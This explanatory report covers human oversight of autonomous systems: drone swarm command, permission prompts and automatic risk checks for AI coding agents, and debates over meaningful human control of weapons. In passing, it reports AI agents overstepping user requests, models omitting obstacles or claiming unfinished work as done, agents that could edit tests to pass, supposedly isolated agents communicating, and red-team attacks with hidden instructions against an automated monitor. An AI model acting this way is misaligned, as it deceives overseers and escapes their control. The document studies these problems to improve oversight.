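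The company can still be unprepared for other kinds of crowding. KQED reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The cause may have been quite different from the one in December.

### Commanding a group as a unit

A message to every car in a region is a simple group command. Group commands also save time when nothing has gone wrong. If an operator gives 20 drones a separate 15-second order each, the last drone gets its order after almost five minutes. A single order to the group takes 15 seconds, and the drones exchange messages to divide the work.

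Individual problems still add up. If each of 100 drones needs 15 seconds of attention once an hour, the operator spends 25 minutes of every hour on them. The drones also need time to rearrange themselves after an order. If the operator sends a correction before they finish, she may make things worse, much as a remote driver does when steering from delayed video.

An operator can command a group by choosing a "play", a prepared pattern of actions with a few blanks to fill in. For a play called "surround", she might pick a building and a start time, and the software would choose the drones and their positions. She can also draw an area on a map and mark it "search" or "keep out", which specifies the place precisely but gives the software little information about purpose or priority.

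Plays work best as one option among several. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) had people direct teams of up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. People did better when they could combine plays with direct orders to single robots than when the interface restricted them to one method, probably because an opponent may do something no play covers.

### One commander and a hundred robots

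The largest field trials of this approach were part of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted small infantry units to be able to use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Teams tested their systems in mock towns at Army training sites.

A team led by Raytheon BBN gave its commander a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the site. He selected plays and could adjust them, while software assigned the vehicles. The team also built a speech interface. Raytheon announced in 2022 that one operator had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones.

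In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the commander's workload during the final trial from several measures, including data from sensors on the commander's body. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander completed the missions. Adams and her colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

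The trial is good evidence that a trained person can launch and redirect a swarm of this size under realistic conditions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary soldiers, because the commander belonged to the team that developed the system. A commander can also complete a mission without noticing everything that happens during it. Someone who sends 20 drones to search a street may not know that one of them has misidentified a resident as a fighter.

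### Orders in ordinary language

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, opened a contest with $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software. Commanders would describe their goals, limits and priorities in plain language, and the software would turn these into instructions for many uncrewed vehicles. The contest shows what the Pentagon wants but isn't evidence that such software works well.

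Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI was supporting some of the competitors, but only by translating commanders' words into digital instructions, with no role in choosing targets. Translating an order is hard to separate completely from making decisions, because a short order such as "Search the north pier and stay away from the ferry" leaves out details that a person or machine has to supply.

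| Step | What the software produces | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into text | The words of the order | It hears "fourth pier" |
| Identify the task and its limits | Search one place, avoid one object | It drops the part about the ferry |
| Match the words to the map | An outline of the pier and the ferry's position | It marks the ferry's empty berth instead of the moving ferry |
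| Fill in missing details | Six drones, 40 metres up, at least 100 metres from the ferry | The operator meant 500 metres |
| Divide the work | A route for each drone | One route crosses the ferry's path |
| Adjust during the flight | A replacement for a failed drone | The replacement never receives the limit on distance |

A menu of plays prevents some of these errors because it offers only actions that the designers defined. Language lets the operator ask for something the designers didn't anticipate, but the software may misunderstand the request and produce a plausible but wrong plan that all six drones carry out.

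A read-back lets the operator check the plan before the drones act on it. Pilots repeat controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes. For a swarm, the screen should show the pier the software has chosen, the routes and a ring around the ferry labelled "100 m", because repeating the operator's words would only confirm that the software recognised them correctly. The screen should also state what the drones will do if they find someone or lose their link.

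With such a display, the operator could spot the wrong pier, the missing ferry or a distance that is too short. She is less likely to spot a bad route among twenty, and after many correct read-backs she may stop looking carefully. A read-back also can't correct a false belief that she and the software share, such as the belief that the ferry will stay in port until noon.

Changes during the flight are harder to handle, because the operator approved the plan before they happened. The software could request her approval again whenever a new plan breaks a limit or enters a new area. If every drone sent its own request after a change in the wind, she would face the same kind of backlog as Waymo's assistants. A single request covering the group's revised plan would take much less of her time.

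## How AI software agents communicate and ask for permission

The language models that turn a commander's sentence into drone routes can also operate ordinary computer programs. An AI software agent does this through tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, search databases or send email. One task may take hundreds of these actions, too many for a person to judge carefully, so developers have to choose which ones need a person's permission.

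### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't delete a file by itself. It writes a request in a set format, and an ordinary program called the client carries it out. The client can ask the user for permission first.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for these requests. The tools sit behind another program, the server. A call goes like this:

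1. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs.
2. The client gives the model this list and the user's task.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs.
4. The client can show the call to the user and wait for her answer.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result or an error.
6. The client passes the result to the model, which picks the next step.

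*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients should show the call's inputs beforehand and keep a log for audits. These recommendations are marked "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", the word used for requirements, so a client that never asks for permission can still comply. The specification does require clients to treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a tool labelled "read-only" might delete things.

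The server can also ask the user a question. Earlier servers commonly paused in the middle of a call while waiting for the user's answer, the Agentic AI Foundation explains. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project changed this so that the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call later with the answer attached. The user can take an hour to respond, but as in any approval design, the call doesn't go through without an answer. An executive at the database company Supabase welcomed the change because the company's tools could now get confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

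The Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires servers to ask questions only while handling a client's request, so every question traces back to something the user or their agent started.

According to its list of changes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) is phasing out its own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what programs do. The protocol also specifies how to attach a shared identifier to each request. If someone turns this on, an investigator can join the records of several programs and read them as one history.

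### How agents pass work to one another

MCP connects an agent to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents, which may come from a different company. The Agentic AI Foundation reduces A2A to four objects:

- An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a piece of work with its own number, state and history.
- A message carries text, files or data.
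- An artifact is what the task produced.

The sending agent can follow the task's state, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 added states for tasks that the other agent rejects and tasks that require a login. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* also lists an operation for cancelling a task in progress, but cancelling can't undo an email that has already been sent.

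The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats the agent that receives a message as potentially opaque, meaning that the sender can't see the receiver's tools, memory or plan. Companies have good reasons to keep these private, but then a person who supervises the sender can't see them either.

### One task, two helpers and a permission request

Suppose a developer at the rescue service notices that the search map shows some buoys in the wrong places. She asks a lead agent on her computer to fix the map. The lead agent hands the repair to helper A, a subagent in the same product, and gets the buoys' current positions from helper B, which belongs to the harbour authority.

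| Step | Message | What the record holds | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer to lead agent: "Fix the buoy positions" | Her words | She can ask to see a plan first |
| 2 | Lead agent to helper A: correct the map and clear out old buoy records | The instruction, if she opens the log | Only if the client asks before it starts a helper |
| 3 | Lead agent to helper B: an A2A task requesting current positions | The task's number, message and state | Helper B can stop for a login |
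| 4 | Helper B to lead agent: a list of 212 positions | The list, without the steps behind it | She can open the list |
| 5 | Helper A to the database server: an MCP call to delete 1,900 records | The tool's name and inputs | The client can ask her, and so can the server |
| 6 | Helper A to lead agent, then lead agent to developer: "Buoy positions fixed" | Both reports | She can check the map |

The mistake happened at step 2, before the permission request at step 5. The lead agent added a deletion that the developer never mentioned, and helper A received it as an instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, describes this problem. Inside a subagent, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's automatic check therefore examines the task when the lead agent delegates it. It examines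 the helper's actions again before the results go back, because a web page or file that the helper read may have contained hidden instructions.

The wording of the request strongly affects whether the developer catches the mistake. A line of database code ending in a date would look routine to her, but "Permanently delete 1,900 buoy records, including 212 still in use" would probably make her stop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in real products are like the first example, a raw command on a single line.

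A short command can have many effects that aren't apparent from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run an installation script, which looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action.

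### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions to see how people supervise agents. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

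Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder reported more skeptically that these users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without an interruption. Turns without approvals may also last longer, which would leave more time to interrupt them. From the start, people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up earlier.

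Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The questions are useful if they come at the right moments, which Anthropic says it can't guarantee.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A person who starts a turn that long will probably do something else while it runs.

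### Do people read the requests?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless when most requests are harmless. People may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the rejected plans don't prove that they are vigilant.

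Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check caught 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers caught 6 that the check had let through. Neither stopped the dangerous command in 110 sessions.

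Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer. The decline during the sessions is harder to dismiss, though, because everyone worked under the same artificial conditions.

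Users appear more careful in surveys, as one would expect when people describe their own behavior. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

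People who check an agent's code closely don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the finished code.

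Developers who were aware of security incidents or bad practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who weren't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much developers used them.

### An independent comparison of three designs

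*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
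|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows safe actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules first: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The poor result for rules is surprising, since people could have blocked whole categories of action in advance. Instead, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, compared with 133 that a person approved.

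The model in the second design correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who then approved 46% of them. A check that refers such actions to the user therefore protects her much less than one that blocks them.

Some of these approvals weren't really errors, because a traveller may be glad to have $12 insurance that she didn't request. The groups were small, and Yan recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, which suggests that satisfaction surveys are a poor test of a permission system.

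People blocked far more here than in Anthropic's experiment. There were at most 18 prompts, and they described consequences in plain language. Unrequested actions were also common, which makes them easier to catch.

### Sandboxes, automatic checks and irreversible steps

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. These limits are set in advance, like the marked search area for a drone, and they work even if nobody reads the permission prompts. In the buoy example, helper A could work on a copy of the database, where deleting 1,900 records would do no harm. Anthropic notes, however, that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. The harbour authority's positions, for example, would still have to reach the sandbox.

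Automatic risk checks use a second model to judge the first one's actions. The review of permission designs reported in May 2026 that screening by risk was the only approach to promise both few interruptions and high security, and that no product had adopted it. In August, Anthropic made a check of this kind the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. It works in stages:

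1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits inside the project's folder.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and stops whatever looks suspicious.
3. A slower check reasons about the stopped actions and releases those it judges harmless.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

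The check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it.

In Anthropic's first tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It could make the same mistake with the instruction "Fix the buoy positions".

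Later results were better but need careful interpretation. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the check and helped reduce its miss rate on invented attacks from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the check, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automatic check (2.4%). However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

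With a check like this, the user is out of the loop for most individual actions. That is probably an improvement for someone who would have clicked "approve" anyway, but Anthropic said it was arguably a step back for someone who reads every request. The company still recommends personal review of important changes to live systems.

A third possibility is for the agent to ask only before irreversible actions. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. (A Claude model classified the actions without seeing what happened afterwards.) If an agent took 500 actions, approving each one at 10 seconds would take the user 83 minutes, mostly on trivial matters. At 0.8%, four of those actions would be irreversible, and the user could review each for two minutes, or eight minutes in total.

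It can be hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent then sends the password somewhere, nobody can undo the disclosure. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of users said they would never let an agent read sensitive data.

### More code than anyone can read

Reviewing finished work instead of answering permission requests becomes impractical when agents write code fast enough. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes porting Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the original code, about 535,000 lines, in 11 days, or about 48,600 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, already quick for careful reading, reviewing each day's work would take about 97 hours.

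In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, yet only 38% relied on automated tests to review the code.

At the speed of the Bun port, engineers have to control agents largely through tests and limits on what the agents can change. A port suits this approach because the old program defines the correct behaviour, and any test it passed should still pass afterwards. A new program has no such standard, so somebody must first decide what it should do. Tests also check only what their authors thought of. An agent that can edit the tests could make them pass without fixing anything, so it should not be able to edit them. The engineer therefore makes her main decisions before the work starts, when she chooses the tests and sets the limits.

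### Can people rely on an agent's report?

A supervisor who can't read the code or the commands depends on the agent's summary, such as "Buoy positions fixed". These summaries aren't always complete. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

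An omission like this can do more damage than a reported failure, because a report of "Fixed" gives the developer no reason to check the work. If helper A couldn't open the list of positions and corrected the map from an old copy, she would want to know before anyone searched with the map.

Users have noticed the problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Salerno and colleagues found that 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One of their interviewees said the work of subagents was practically impossible to follow. The developer in the buoy example, for instance, learns what helper A did only from the lead agent's summary of helper A's own summary.

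A record that the agent didn't write is better evidence than its own account. The client's log shows which calls went out, the database shows how many records remain, and a test shows whether the map now puts a known buoy in the right place. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. The developer has no log of the tools used by an outside agent such as helper B, so she has to check the positions themselves against another source.

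A log covers only the channels that someone thought to record. METR, an independent evaluator, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

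## What makes human control meaningful

Even a complete log of who approved an action can't show whether that person understood the request, had time to refuse it or could have changed the outcome. People who debate autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what approval alone doesn't guarantee, and researchers now apply it to cars, medicine and AI in general. Roughly, it means enough human involvement for people to determine, and answer for, what a machine does. People agree much less about what counts as enough.

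### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group that takes its name from a treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on UK policy. It wanted people to control each individual attack. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the group's three requirements:

- Information: the people who plan and launch an attack know enough about the target area, the reasons the system suggested a target, the mission's goals and the weapon's effects.
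- Action: a person starts the attack by doing something, such as pressing a button.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, derives the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

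These premises exclude weapons that nobody controls and designs in which the operator just clicks to approve. They deliberately leave open the many possibilities in between. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to negotiate the details, though diplomats have since moved towards other wordings. Roff and Moyes suggest predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where events move too fast for people, another machine may intervene.

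Trabucco doubts that Article 36's requirements form a separate standard. The laws of war already require attackers to gather such information, and waiting for a person to act gives up much of the advantage of autonomy. Accountability, she argues, matters only after an attack and so doesn't affect what the weapon does. This last objection seems too quick because, as Roff and Moyes point out, people behave differently when they expect to face consequences. A designer who expects an inquiry has a reason to test the search aircraft's software in winter as well as summer.

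### Three components for weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worried that the phrase could become an empty platitude. They studied what its supporters had said and how people use existing weapons, and proposed three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
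3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control it effectively.

This list does not require the operator to see the target or be able to stop the weapon after launch. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. Computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, and say that any usable definition has to fit such cases.

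People other than the operator can also hold most of the control. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made this point in 2019 with the example of a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud. Other people have already identified the target, recommended the bomb and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the right place and releases the bomb.

Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about whether it adds anything to existing law. Some see it as a design principle that helps people comply with the laws of war. Others would ban a weapon that lacked such control even if its use complied with every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre identify three problems this extra rule might solve: a malfunction might leave nobody accountable, people might stop making the moral judgements themselves, and a faulty weapon might attack many wrong targets before anyone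 could stop it.

### Tracking and tracing

The three components describe what an operator should know and how she should prepare, but they are less useful for judging whether a machine that acts hours later is still under her control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

One account of meaningful human control starts from "guidance control", an idea developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Someone walking to a shop would turn back if she learned it was closed, so she has guidance control over her walk. A sleepwalker on the same route lacks it because she would keep going even if the shop were closed.

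Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from minds to machines, with two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and can properly answer for it.

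Tracking is about what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as whether the aircraft would have kept its raft if an object had been a seal. Tracing is about people's knowledge and position. Causing the outcome by pressing a button isn't enough, because criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who lacked these would be unfair, and courts might well refuse to do it.

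### The search aircraft under both conditions

When the search aircraft drops a raft, the relevant reasons are to help swimmers, to save rafts for people who need them and to avoid hitting anyone. The table applies both conditions to several versions of the aircraft.

| Arrangement | Tracking: does the drop respond to these reasons? | Tracing: can someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, with the label "swimmer, 87%" but no picture | Barely, because the operator would approve a seal with the same label | No, if nobody has learned that the software does worse in winter |
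| Approval, with a clear picture and enough time | Yes, because she can refuse a seal | Yes, if she knows the software's common mistakes |
| Veto, with a working link | Yes, as long as she is watching | Yes, on the same condition |
| Veto, with a countdown that continues after the link fails | Only as far as the software can recognise the facts | Only if whoever chose this lost-link behaviour understood the risk |
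| Advance limits: two rafts and two hours, over water that a survey has just found free of seals and boats | Largely, because the planner built her reasons into the limits | Yes, if she knows the error rate and accepted the risk |

The operator who sees only a label fails both conditions despite being in the loop, while the planner, who is out of the loop for each drop, may well meet them.

The planner's success depends on the facts not changing after she checks them. If a kayak race enters the area an hour later, she has a new reason to hold back the rafts, but the aircraft can't respond to it. If the aircraft carries a missile instead, a person's surrender is a reason not to fire, but a heat sensor can't detect it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to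 everything morally relevant around them.

The conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. An operator may want to keep the last raft for a child she expects to find, while the rescue service's policy is to help the first person found. The aircraft can't track both, so someone still has to decide whose reasons take priority.

### Can control end at launch?

Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a much more permissive view, in which people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can stop. His argument runs roughly as follows:

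1. Nobody fully controls the results of any weapon. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building may injure someone he couldn't see, but he still controls the grenade.
2. Control therefore requires a competent person who can foresee roughly what the weapon will do and can narrow the range of outcomes.
3. She can do this before launch by limiting the weapon's range, explosive power, area, time and targets.
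4. A weapon that follows those limits extends her will, even while she is out of the loop.

He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would therefore keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are at home.

Wood adds that requiring people to control each attack would rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades. He also argues that an analyst who defers to the recommendations of advisory software has handed over her judgement, even though she formally makes every decision. He calls such software "will-offloading" and thinks it can undermine control more than a weapon that acts alone within well-chosen limits. The 20-second checks in officers' account of Lavender would be an extreme case of such deference.

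Wood also rejects the tracking condition. Suppose he sets his office thermostat in the morning and forgets that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room. The thermostat doesn't respond to that moral reason, but Wood says he still controls it and has used it badly. Similarly, he thinks someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and is criminally negligent.

Defenders of tracking can reply that this makes control too easy to achieve. If blind firing counts as meaningful control, then we learn little about whether anyone should use a weapon by proving that it is under such control. Wood largely accepts this, and says he isn't arguing for deploying such weapons. He also assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field.

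The time that passes after launch is a more serious problem. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object that if control ends at launch, a state still owes civilians a duty of care but can no longer act on it as events change. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a civilian vehicle entering the area is 2% each hour. Over 24 hours, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Wood's commander may have good control over a one-hour mission but much less over a day-long one, even with the same weapon and the same limits on its area and targets.

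### Command instead of control

Armies already rely on people whom commanders can't constantly supervise. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating autonomous machines in a similar way. Under "mission command", which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander sets out a mission's purpose, limits and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

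The case for letting machines act without waiting for human approval is strongest in war. An enemy will try to jam any link that a supervisor depends on, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from AI. Hepworth and colleagues think it makes little sense to build an autonomous machine and then restrict it so tightly that it can't use its autonomy. They would hold the commander and her unit accountable through existing military rules.

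In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and she picks one with partial cover. She tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3%, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves.

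When the link failed, the software relaxed a limit because its other instructions gave priority to saving the soldier. Almost anyone would want the vehicle to keep going in this case, but an armed vehicle with the same freedom might cross a boundary that its commander had meant to be absolute. Commanders would need to mark some limits as fixed and others as adjustable, and to know beforehand how the software treats each kind.

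Machines also differ from human subordinates. A soldier shares much of her commander's training and culture, can refuse an unlawful order and can face punishment. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, and that shared understanding, intent and initiative carry over only partly. They also warn that people may see loyalty where there is none. Soldiers might think a vehicle that keeps following their sergeant has bonded with him, when it follows him only because of a quirk in its training.

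This dispute is partly about what the terms mean. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, a commander who understands a machine's weaknesses could have meaningful control by giving it an order that it reliably follows. The meaning of "meaningful human command" isn't entirely settled either. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and based it on the advance directives that patients write for their doctors. Those directives are closer to limits set in advance than to a general statement of intent.

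### Different weapons, different control

Amoroso and Tamburrini think both sides make the mistake of looking for one rule for every weapon. They start from what human control is for. It should act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives and property. How much control this requires depends on three questions:

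| Question | Reasons for stricter control | Reasons for looser control |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mission? | Attacking people, or targets that turn up during the mission | Stopping incoming shells, or striking targets that people chose beforehand |
| Where does it take place? | Civilians or friendly forces may be present | A structured area without civilians |
| How does the weapon work? | It learns, loiters or coordinates as a swarm | Its behaviour is easy to predict |

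People would choose the targets unless states had agreed on an exception. These exceptions would be "if-then" rules, and a state that used one might have to tell the other states which weapon the exception covered and why.

This handles differences that a single rule would miss. A gun that fires at incoming rockets and a drone that hunts people in a city both act faster than a supervisor can think, but most people would want much more control over the drone. Asking the questions together also helps. For example, Patriot's automatic mode was defensive, which would favour looser control, but it operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

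One drawback of this approach is that states would have to negotiate many exceptions, and each state would have a reason to describe its own weapons as defensive. Another is that an area that is free of civilians when a mission starts may not stay that way. Wood could also object that the proposed exceptions cover approval and veto designs but not weapons with humans out of the loop, so his anti-tank weapon would be unacceptable even in an empty desert. Since the framework is meant to vary with context, it isn't obvious why no context could justify such a weapon.

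### When nobody is responsible, or the wrong person is

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic. The operator didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't have predicted the choice, and each programmer wrote only a small part of the software. A soldier who deliberately made the same choice might have committed a war crime, but here nobody had the necessary intention.

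Hepworth and colleagues argue that such gaps don't exist because a weapon's use always results from a chain of human decisions. That chain exists, but the people in it can each contribute to an outcome that none of them could reasonably have foreseen. The tracing condition therefore requires a person with the right understanding, and designers have to make sure there is one before anything goes wrong.

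When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest operator, even though that person may have had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Her examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on the level in a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with a filter and the interface had given the operators misleading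 information.

Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift (a stall). The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept as valid. When he lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

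The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's staffing and late alert had made her job harder, but she had also been streaming a show. She was partly to blame, but that does not absolve the people who designed her job.

Interfaces can create a moral crumple zone by making a veto look like an approval. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco imagines a drone that gives its operator 15 seconds to authorise a strike on a vehicle that is about to reach a residential area. She is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public then asks whether she had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks people should also ask about the developers and about the planner who allowed the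 drone to strike there. Someone other than the operator decided that silence after a request for authorisation would count as consent.

### When a human in the loop is only a reassurance

Wilson and colleagues criticise "humanwashing", the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people. They cite Ben Green's 2022 argument that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green argued that these requirements let government agencies adopt flawed software and avoid blame for the harm it does, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. He found no good evidence that people can reliably catch these mistakes.

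The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two worked better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A reviewer who improves decisions today could therefore make them worse once the software improves, although the organisation's description of its oversight would stay the same.

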